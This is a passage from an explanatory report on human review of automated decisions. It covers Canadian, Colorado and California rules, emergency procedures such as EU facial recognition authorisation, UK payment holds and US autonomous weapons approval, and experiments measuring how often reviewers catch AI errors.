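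Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has bound federal departments since 2019, requires more human involvement when a decision's effects are more serious. Officials complete a questionnaire that places each system at one of four levels, from level I, where a decision's effects are reversible and brief, to level IV, where they are irreversible and perpetual. Systems at levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

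The directive also requires what it calls peer review for systems at level II and above. Suitable reviewers include government experts, university researchers and specialist contractors, and level IV requires more than one expert or publication in a peer-reviewed journal. These experts examine the system before it goes into use, when they can find a faulty design that would affect thousands of applicants. They do not review its later decisions about particular people, so Canada relies on officials and appeals to catch individual errors, such as an applicant's file that contains somebody else's tax return.

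### Colorado: who reviews, and what they examine

Colorado has described a reviewer's duties in the most detail. Its Act applies from 1 January 2027 to AI that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. Someone who receives an adverse decision can ask for "meaningful human review", which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

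The General Assembly defined that review by setting requirements for the reviewer. The company chooses the reviewer, who must have authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained, consider the relevant primary evidence available, and understand the system's purpose, its limits and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer also may not "default to the system output", which amounts to a ban on automation bias. The definition does not require the reviewer to be independent of the original decision or an expert in its subject.

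The state's lawyers proposed both in August 2026, in a draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. The department revised the rules in October and again before adopting them in November. The draft required that, "whenever feasible", the reviewer be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. The reviewer also needed enough knowledge of the subject to match the seriousness of the case. Senior managers could not steer the reviewer's decision, and the company had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. These conditions would have helped the Polish advisers, though a reviewer who works for the company still has reasons to avoid embarrassing it.

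The draft also distinguished between checking the system and checking the case. In one example, a property company refuses to renew a tenant's lease because the AI has counted past rule violations. The tenant has proof that an investigation cleared them of some of these violations. Rerunning the system would not help because it would still lack this information, so the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence. In a second example, the refused tenant has a perfect record and the system's data are correct, which suggests a malfunction. The reviewer should have the system examined, then either rerun the decision on a corrected version or judge the evidence afresh.

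A third example describes a weaker review. A shop's AI refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer confirms that the software worked and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. The draft required nothing more. But a system can work as designed and still be wrong about a customer, whose low score may come from someone else's debt. A review of the software will not find this error unless the customer raises it.

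### Colorado: when a company can refuse a review

The August draft listed seven factors for deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable, and no single factor was decisive. Most correspond to something in the earlier calculation.

| Factor in the August draft | Closest part of the calculation |
|---|---|
| Type of review required | Length and cost of the review |
| Magnitude of the harm | Loss from a wrong decision |
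| Reversibility of the outcome | Share of the loss that later review can recover |
| Value of examining the primary evidence | Chance that the review finds an error |
| Marginal cost and technical feasibility | Cost of the reviewer's time |
| Availability of qualified reviewers | Reviewers' hours and the queue |
| Company's size and capacity | None |

The AI's error rate is not listed separately, so a company could not avoid reviews just by showing that its system is usually right. Wrongful overrides are not listed either, though they cost a lender money because each one is a loan to somebody who will not repay it.

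The draft required the company to prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable. If a decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, such as housing, the draft presumed that a review was reasonable unless it was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome.

That presumption seems to conflict with the earlier result that later review is worth little when the harm is irreversible. The draft dealt with this by requiring companies, where possible, to suspend the adverse decision until the review was complete. For a tenant about to lose a lease, the suspension keeps the home available while somebody looks at the evidence. It helps a rejected job applicant much less, because it does not create a job offer and the employer may fill the post in the meantime.

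The adopted rules keep firm deadlines. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruitment newsletter that quotes the November text, reports that a company has 30 days after a rejection to explain the AI's role. It must confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45. An applicant who requests a review as soon as the explanation arrives could therefore wait 75 days from the rejection, while the time to harm in hiring is usually weeks. Laws on urgent medical cover set much shorter limits.

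Staney also reports that AI "may not assist" in the review. This prevents a company from having a second model approve the first one's decision, which matters if both models tend to miss the same things. It also makes each review slower. Experiments can test whether AI help makes a reviewer better or worse. The August draft applied the bar to "automated decision-making technology", a legal term that excludes some tools used solely to summarise or organise information, so a reviewer might still have been able to use software to organise a long file.

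### Colorado: proving that a person decided

A company can also avoid these duties if the AI did not materially influence the decision, but the adopted rules place the burden of showing this on the company. Staney quotes a rule that presumes influence whenever the system produces a score, ranking or recommendation about someone and the company looks at it before or during the decision.

In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's own review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager simply hires the top-scoring candidate. Useful evidence includes proof that the reviewer independently considered substantial information other than the score, had the authority and expertise to assess it, and had the time reasonably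 necessary to do so. Time pressure is therefore relevant to the legal test, and an employer that allows its recruiters thirty seconds per candidate would have difficulty showing that they made up their own minds.

Evidence that the employer has departed from the AI's output also counts. The August draft similarly said that a complete reversal indicates a meaningful review. Both treat disagreement as a sign of quality, but the engineer who blocked the factory's proposed cuts at random would have produced plenty of such evidence, while a careful recruiter working with a very accurate system might have almost none.

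These rules are untested in practice because enforcement is on hold. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the Colorado law that the new Act replaced. The compliance company KPA dates the federal court order blocking enforcement to 27 April, and considered the case overtaken by the new Act for practical purposes. But Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, still described enforcement as suspended in October, and in December Staney reported that the suspension would last until two weeks after the judge rules.

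Even without the order, enforcement would be lenient at first. For actions brought before 2030, the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), describes a 60-day period to correct violations that can be corrected. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and it gives individuals no new right to sue, so a person whose review was a sham would have to persuade the attorney general to act.

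### California's higher threshold

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they cover fewer systems. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different". California's rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

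A California employer with a careful hiring manager is therefore outside the rules, while the same employer in Colorado is covered unless it can produce evidence to the contrary. California's approach gives businesses a reason to involve a competent person before the decision takes effect, which can prevent errors instead of correcting them later. It also gives them a reason to describe a hurried glance as analysis. Where the rules apply, people can generally opt out of the automated decision, but a business doesn't have to offer this if it provides an appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

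The technology industry would have preferred California's test in Colorado. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, argued in July that Colorado's wording was too broad because it covers any output that affects a decision and is more than a trivial factor in it. A narrower test would spare companies from documenting minor uses of AI, but it would also exclude systems like SCHUFA's if a loan officer looked at a few other documents before following the score.

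### Too expensive, too weak, or the wrong remedy

Businesses objected most strongly to the timetable. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, warned that its members might have two months or less between the final rules and the date they take effect. In that time they would have to find and train qualified reviewers, give them access to the evidence, and build systems to track each case. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months and complained that the state had published no figures for the cost of compliance. The attorney general's office had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that this promise does not bind anyone later.

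The complaint about time is persuasive, since a review service set up in a hurry is likely to produce rushed reviews. Cost is a weaker objection, because the Act requires reviews only on request and only to the extent commercially reasonable. The insurer in the earlier example had too few reviewers to check all 1,200 of its daily refusals properly. If only 5% of those people asked for a review, the same staff could spend two hours on each of the 60 cases. Crenshaw even named human review as a high-impact duty that should come first if the state phased in the rules.

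Consumer advocates thought the rules were too weak. EPIC, a privacy group, joined two other organisations in urging the state to strengthen them, and one of its lawyers testified at the public hearing. Kerry Thornhill argued in a separate comment, Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, that people need to know the grounds for a decision before they can challenge it effectively. Thornhill also wanted companies to record what their reviewers actually considered. The August draft required a record of the evidence available to the reviewer, but that record could list a forty-page file that the reviewer never opened. The draft also required written reasons specific to the evidence, which are harder to produce without reading the file.

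Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, rejects the approach that all these laws share. Green examined 41 policies and compared what they expected of human overseers with research on how people use algorithms. The research suggested that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, because they follow bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. A legal duty to involve a person can make matters worse, because it reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a flawed system it might otherwise have had to reject. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the caseworker who approved the output rather than the officials who bought the software.

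Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then be able to examine and reject the plan before the agency could use the system. Canada's expert reviews resemble part of this process, but they focus more on the algorithm than on the people who will supervise it.

One difficulty with Green's proposal is that an agency may not be able to measure its reviewers' performance before they have worked with the system. A trial with planted errors could provide an estimate, though people may be more alert in a trial than in their third year on the job. Besides catching errors, a review lets a tenant present evidence to a person and receive reasons, which is valuable even if the decision stands. Tenants would lose this if lawmakers dropped the right to a review because reviewers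 are unreliable. Green's argument does not require lawmakers to drop that right, but it does mean that a government should not cite it as proof that the system is safe to use.

The laws in force require much less evidence than Green does. They specify a reviewer's training, authority and access to information, but they do not set a minimum catch rate or require anyone to measure the catch rate. The August draft would have made Colorado companies record whether each reviewer approved, changed or overrode the output. An official could have calculated an overturn rate from those records, but not a catch rate.

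## Rules for urgent cases: act first, hold, or review faster

Colorado gives companies 45 days to finish a review, and EU platforms have two weeks to answer a driver. Neither deadline helps someone whose loss comes within hours. Lawmakers and officials have dealt with urgent cases in four main ways. They let the action start and require approval afterwards, freeze the action while someone checks it, shorten the review, or approve in advance the conditions under which a system may act alone.

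### Starting now and asking afterwards

Suppose someone abducts a child from a railway station. Police could connect the station's cameras to a facial recognition system that compares every passer-by with a photograph of the child. The EU's AI Act generally bans police from using such live identification in public places. It makes exceptions for a few purposes, including searches for abducted people, but only in countries whose own law permits them. Police must also first get authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority.

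Article 5(3) of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, relaxes this last condition in an emergency. Police may start at once if they request authorisation without undue delay and within 24 hours. In the abduction case, they would have until six the next evening to ask. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data from that use, according to the European Commission's *Recital 35* page.

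ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 35 Authorisation obligation* counts a case as urgent only if getting authorisation beforehand is "effectively and objectively impossible". Police in a country that keeps a judge on call at night therefore have fewer occasions to start without authorisation. When they do, they must keep the use to the minimum necessary and explain why they could not ask earlier.

The procedure's weak point is that the 24-hour deadline applies only to the request. The Act leaves the timetable for a decision to national law, so the cameras could keep identifying people while the request is pending. Deleting the data also doesn't help a man officers have already stopped because the system mistook him for the kidnapper. Acting first makes sense only if enough of the harm can be undone. The judge reviews the decision to switch the system on, not each match it produces.

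Article 26(10) gives police up to 48 hours to request authorisation for searching recorded footage for a particular suspect or convicted person, even when there is no emergency. The longer deadline is hard to justify by urgency, since recordings will usually still exist the next day. A better argument is that searching old footage for one suspect is less intrusive than scanning a crowd live, though the footage also shows everyone else in the crowd.

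The rule also has a large exception. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 26.10*, police need no authorisation to initially identify a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. A false match at that stage can direct an investigation at an innocent person before any judge is involved. The 48-hour rule also does not bind anyone yet. The law firm Steptoe reports that amendments to the AI Act have entered into force, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date.

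Emergency surveillance warrants follow the same pattern, sometimes with a firmer deadline. Under the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the attorney general can authorise a wiretap without a court order but must apply for one within seven days. The wiretap must end if the court has not approved it by then. If the court refuses, the government generally cannot use what it collected as evidence.

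### Holding the action during the review

UK banks normally have to complete a payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, they and other payment firms have had more time to hold and check a payment when they suspect authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money, for example by posing as their solicitor. Fraud software can flag such a payment instantly, but staff may need to ring the customer and find out who the recipient is.

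According to FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024), a bank can delay a payment longer if, by the end of the first business day after the order, it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. It can then hold the payment for up to three more business days, but no longer than it needs to decide whether to pay. A payment ordered on Monday can wait until the end of Friday, and one ordered on Thursday until the end of the following Wednesday.

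The bank must also tell the customer about the delay. If it refuses the payment, it must normally give its reasons, according to a summary on the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's website.

FIN's *FCA updates payments and e-money Approach Document* reports that the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, expects the suspicion to have an "objective factual foundation". A high score from fraud software may not be enough if nobody at the bank can explain it. Because of this condition, a person has to look at the case before the long part of the hold begins.

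Delaying a payment follows the same idea as blocking the factory server's link to the office network, or suspending a tenant's eviction as Colorado's draft rules proposed. It works well because stolen money is hard to recover once criminals have moved it through several accounts, whereas a delayed payment can usually still go through.

Holding a payment can itself cause harm. A family whose deposit arrives on Friday instead of Tuesday may lose the house they were buying. The bank is liable for interest and charges that the delay causes the payer, but that money would not get the house back. If one in ten held payments is fraudulent, the bank delays nine genuine payments for every fraudulent one it holds.

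Banks also have a financial reason to hold too many payments, because they must generally reimburse victims of this kind of fraud up to £85,000. The FCA notes that firms are not required to use the power, and that the policy aims to limit the effect on legitimate payments.

### Reviewing faster

US health insurers often require approval before they pay for a treatment, and some use AI to help decide. The private plans that provide Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people, normally have seven days to answer a request for treatment and 30 days to decide an appeal against a refusal. In urgent cases both limits fall to 72 hours.

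A case is urgent if the normal wait could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or ability to recover fully. The plan decides whether a patient's own request meets this test, but it has to accept a doctor's judgment that a case is urgent. The doctor has usually seen the patient and, unlike the plan, saves no money from a delay. But doctors also have little reason to choose standard review for a borderline case. If they marked most requests as urgent, the urgent queue would grow and reviewers would have less time for the patients who most need it.

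If the plan refused on medical grounds, the rules also require the reviewer to be a doctor with suitable expertise who took no part in the refusal. This is peer review, but it is not fully independent because the doctor may still work for the plan. If the plan upholds its refusal, it must send the case to an outside reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask. The outside reviewer also has 72 hours in an urgent case.

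These deadlines are still long compared with the course of some illnesses. A patient who needs all three decisions could wait nine days, not counting the time to file the appeal and transfer the papers. In some circumstances, the plan can also extend its own deadlines by up to 14 days. Emergency treatment avoids these delays because federal law forbids plans from requiring prior approval for it. In these most urgent cases, the insurer reviews the claim after treatment instead of speeding up prior approval.

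The EU's deadline for removing terrorist content is far shorter, but it starts only after a national authority has examined the post and issued a removal order. Since June 2022, a platform that receives such an order has had one hour to remove the post or block it throughout the EU.

An hour may be enough for the platform's staff to notice that the order contains the wrong web address, but it is rarely enough to find out whether a violent video comes from a terrorist group or from a journalist reporting on one. Platforms that persistently miss the deadline risk fines of up to 4% of their worldwide turnover, which gives platforms good reason to remove content before reviewing it, or to automate the removal.

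The more careful check comes after the removal. The platform must keep the removed material for six months in case someone successfully challenges the order. If the order came from another EU country, the platform or the author has 48 hours to ask the authority in the platform's home country to examine it, and that authority has 72 hours to decide. Even a successful challenge could come too late for a post about an election the next day.

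### Approving the limits in advance

An incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond, too little time for any of these procedures. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) moves most of the human judgement to an earlier date. It governs autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them.

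Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the armed forces can use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second.

Before development, reviewers check that the design keeps attacks within the time and area that commanders intend and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before use, they check that the weapon has performed reliably in realistic tests, that its operators can understand and deactivate it, and that lawyers have reviewed it. If the weapon cannot keep an attack within the intended time and area, it must stop the attack or get further operator input before continuing.

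These officials review the weapon before it has made any decisions. They may have months to examine it, but they have to anticipate the situations in which it will be used. Suppose they approve a system for use on the open sea, and a commander later wants to use it near a port full of fishing boats. The directive requires a new senior review if the software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them, but somebody has to recognise that the change is that large.

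Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the highest level of approval. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend staffed bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, against attacks too fast or too numerous for ordinary responses. These systems may attack only objects, such as missiles, and an operator must be able to stop them before they do unacceptable damage. The exemption therefore applies to the weapons that give people the least time to intervene, although the ordinary testing and legal reviews are still required. Their limited purpose makes the exemption easier to justify, but military incidents show that a system built to shoot down missiles can also hit a friendly aircraft.

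The larger gap is that the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review altogether in cases of "urgent military need". The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require the department to carry out the missed review later, whereas police who use Article 5(3) must still go to a judge. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the waiver a significant loophole.

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days. The department must give the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. The committees can ask questions, but the section does not give them a vote on whether the waiver continues.

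These provisions come from the January 2023 edition of the directive. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. Anyone relying on the 2023 exemptions or waiver should check them against the latest edition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. Frequent revision suits a fast-changing technology, but it also makes it easier to loosen the conditions without public debate.

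In the same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would give the senior review a firmer legal basis. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the department to collect reports of failures and near misses. With this information, investigators could review particular attacks afterwards. But the draft would rely heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department proposed to cut by two-thirds.

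### When nobody answers

The four designs give different results when a reviewer misses the deadline or never responds.

| Urgent decision | If the reviewer stays silent | Who bears the loss if that is the wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition (EU) | It continues after police have asked, unless national law sets a limit | People the cameras scan or misidentify |
| Foreign intelligence wiretap (US) | It ends after seven days | The investigators and anyone they were protecting |
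| Suspicious payment (UK) | The hold runs out and the bank must pay unless it refuses | The fraud victim, or the banks that reimburse them |
| Request for urgent treatment (Medicare plans) | Silence counts as a refusal, which the patient can appeal | The patient |
| Appeal over urgent treatment (Medicare plans) | The refusal stands for now, and the case goes to an outside reviewer | The patient, until the outside reviewer decides |
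| Challenge to a terrorist content order (EU) | The post stays down | The author and the audience |
| Senior review of a new autonomous weapon (US) | The weapon stays out of use | Forces that could have used it |
| Supervised missile defence (US) | It fires | Anyone it hits by mistake |

The defaults work best when the party that can bring about a decision also loses if none is made. Investigators with an emergency wiretap need the court's approval to keep listening, so they have good reason to apply early and send complete papers. A bank that takes too long to decide on a payment may owe its customer interest, and it may have to reimburse the money if it pays a criminal.

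A health insurer, by contrast, gains from delay because it keeps its money while a refused treatment goes unpaid. Sending an overdue appeal to an outside reviewer reduces this advantage, because the insurer loses control of the case. Police running live facial recognition have the least reason to press the authority for a quick decision, since they can keep using the system while they wait. A national law could correct this by requiring them to stop if nobody has approved the use within, say, 48 hours of its start.

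An automatic time limit doesn't suit every emergency action. If the factory's security system reconnected the server after an hour unless an engineer confirmed the disconnection, an intruder who knew about the limit could wait for it to expire. It would be safer to restore only the link to the production line by default until someone had looked at the logs.

### Whether emergencies become routine

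An exception meant for rare emergencies can become routine because people find it quicker to use. US surveillance offers some evidence of this. Attorney General John Ashcroft told the Senate in 2003 that he had approved more than 170 emergency requests under the foreign intelligence law in the previous year, more than three times the total for the 23 years before the 11 September 2001 attacks. The government made about 1,200 applications under the law in 2002, so roughly one in seven began as an emergency. These numbers alone do not prove abuse, because the threat had really changed and the court still had to consider each case.

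The FBI's "exigent letters" are a clearer example. The US Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2007 that the bureau had sent telephone companies more than 700 of these letters over about three years. The FBI used them to request customers' records immediately, citing an emergency, and in many it promised that a subpoena would follow. The inspector general found that some letters involved no emergency and that agents had often not requested the promised subpoenas. Courts were not expecting the subpoenas, so a judge could not notice that they were missing.

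The one-hour rule does not seem to have spread in the same way. The European Commission counted at least 349 removal orders between June 2022 and the end of 2023, which is few for the whole EU. But that count excludes authorities' requests for platforms to remove posts voluntarily, and it does not show how many orders were mistaken.

The main rule for autonomous weapons may hardly ever be used. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The military news site Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review or the department had waived the review for those that did. The department told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the process for any particular weapon.

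Congress should now be able to tell these explanations apart. Besides the notices of waivers, it is due to receive annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The public may learn less, because the department can put waiver details in a classified annex.

For live facial recognition, the AI Act requires national authorities to report each year how many authorisation requests were decided and the results. A rising share of refusals would be a warning that police were too quick to start using it, but a low share would be as hard to interpret as any other low overturn rate. It would help if countries also published how many uses began without authorisation and how long each ran before a judge ruled on it.

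## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

A reviewer can meet the deadline and still approve a wrong decision. To measure how often this happens, researchers show people answers from an AI system, including some the researchers know are wrong.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate them on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

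| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows how often each group caught the AI's errors. Even the most experienced group caught fewer than half. The middle column shows wrongful overrides, because a radiologist who gave a wrong rating after a correct suggestion must have rejected the suggestion. All three groups did this nearly one time in five.

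Someone who accepted every suggestion would have rated 70% of the 40 mammograms correctly. By the percentages in the table, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% correctly overall, and the very experienced about 71%. Review therefore made the results worse when the radiologists were inexperienced and barely improved them when they were very experienced. If the very experienced group had behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, their overrides would have lowered its accuracy to about 80%. However, these figures treat all rating errors as equally serious, and catching a missed cancer may outweigh several small disagreements about harmless tissue.

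Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, noted that the mammogram experiment did not include a comparison with unaided reading, so some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate even without a misleading suggestion. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) did include this comparison, with nine readers examining 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal in 63% of readings without the AI and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings either way. This is weak evidence that AI errors don't affect very experienced readers, because each group contributed only 30 such readings, and especially given the mammogram results.

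Those errors were false alarms, but an eye-tracking study of mammogram readers, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, also covers missed cancers. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. A rule to weigh the evidence carefully would not help much here, because the readers had hardly looked at the part of the image that contained it.

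### When people lower the AI's accuracy

The radiologists' results fit a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which predate today's language models. Each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The pooled results use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average scores as a number of standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary.

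On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but they did worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The second comparison is the relevant one for deciding whether to add a reviewer to an AI system, because the first only shows that the AI helps the reviewer.

When people alone outperformed the AI, people and AI together beat both by 0.46, but when the AI alone was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments cited in the review used the same design for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both in identifying birds and in detecting fake hotel reviews. People were right 81% of the time on the birds, and the two together 90%. On the fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the two together 69%.

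Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This supports having peers review the output rather than letting any employee check it. It also means that peers become harder to find as AI improves. Average accuracy alone is not enough to decide whether to keep a weaker reviewer, because someone who lowers it might still prevent a few very serious errors.

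In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the results. The agents found 420 eligible papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. It is also too uncertain to show that the shortfall has grown since 2024.

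Results were better in experiments where people and AI did different parts of a task. That may be a reason to have reviewers check something specific instead of repeating the AI's whole decision. But the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The researchers also checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

### Doctors and language models

Laws commonly require reviewers to be trained to understand AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025, of 44 doctors who had already completed 20 hours of such training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult answers from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors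 into three of the six answers.

The doctors who received correct answers named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some wrong ones. Only half of the second group's cases contained an error, so the drop in accuracy on those cases was probably about twice as large as the difference between the groups. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of the doctors used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The 20 hours of training were not enough to prevent the drop, but the trial had no untrained group, so it does not show whether they helped.

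In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) used the AI's own mistakes rather than planted ones. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. A control group worked without AI, while three other groups saw answers from GPT-4, which newer models had long surpassed by the time the study appeared. The first of these groups saw a single diagnosis, the second saw five possible diagnoses ranked by likelihood, each with a short justification, and the third saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

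Radiologists repeated the AI's errors most often when it gave a ranked list of diagnoses, even though doctors often list several possibilities to avoid settling on one too early. When the AI's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists with the list gave that same diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. With a single answer they did so in 25% to 31% of cases, and with step-by-step reasoning in about 30%. Part of the gap may come from differences in the cases, because the AI made more errors in the list format and some of those errors may have been easier to believe.

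The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate overall, scoring 12 percentage points above the control group. But the AI was also more accurate in that format. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in all three formats, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

In all these medical experiments, the AI was wrong in a fifth to a half of cases, which is probably far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Errors this frequent give doctors good reason to stay alert, but they may stop looking if only one case in a hundred contains an error. Research on visual search has found that people miss rare targets more often than common ones, so doctors could catch an even smaller share of errors at work. However, no patient would suffer from a mistake in these experiments, and some doctors might check real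 cases more carefully.

### Adding a second person

If one reviewer misses many errors, an organisation might add another. Aviation researchers tested adding a second reviewer long before language models, using cockpit systems that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. They divided automation bias into commission errors (following a wrong instruction) and omission errors (missing what the system did not flag).

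In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-student crews with students working alone. The crews made omission and commission errors as often as the individuals did. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. In 2001 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported a similar experiment with professional aircrews in a flight simulator. A second pilot again did not remove the bias, and this time neither training nor on-screen reminders to verify the automation made a difference.

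One reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share responsibility for the result. A reviewer who knows a colleague will also check the case may check it less carefully, and the colleague may do the same. This problem is separate from shared blind spots, because two engineers with completely different expertise can both miss an obvious error if each assumes the other has read the logs.

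In two experiments reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), participants checked an automated process, either alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. An experiment of the same design at the Technical University of Berlin put 46 people in a simulated chemical plant. Some worked alone, others learned that a crewmate would monitor the same process, and a third group also learned that the researchers would track each person's checks and report the results to them. People who had a partner but expected no individual feedback checked the automation significantly less than the other two groups. They were also more likely to miss unexpected failures.

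The effect can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. In the factory example, two engineers who each catch 60% of mistakes together catch 84% if they err independently. But if sharing the job lowers each engineer's catch rate to 40%, the pair catches only 64%, which hardly justifies paying a second engineer. If each engineer's rate falls below about 37%, the pair catches fewer mistakes than one engineer working alone.

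Individual feedback is easy to provide where a computer can count the checks, but a general reminder about responsibility may not be enough. In an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, making airline pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

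The same pilots sometimes remembered instrument readings that supported their decision but had never appeared. This is a problem for laws that rely on reviewers' own accounts, such as Colorado's draft requirement for written reasons. A reviewer could honestly record evidence that was not in the file. A log of the documents the reviewer opened would be harder to get wrong.

### Changing what the reviewer sees

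Another approach is to make reviewers think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of doing this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. One version made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another showed the suggestion only on request, and a third made them wait for it. Taken together, these versions led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when they were shown an answer and an explanation. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. But people gave the worst ratings to the versions that most reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions, so an employer that let its staff choose would probably end up with a less effective design.

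Deciding first can also make people too reluctant to change their minds. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first protects reviewers' independence, so they could catch more of the AI's errors but also wrongly override it more often. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong.

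A warning can instead direct attention to doubtful cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional help from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of its answers contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, on each answer, a traffic light summarising accuracy ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other doctors, though the true benefit could plausibly be between 1 and 14 points.

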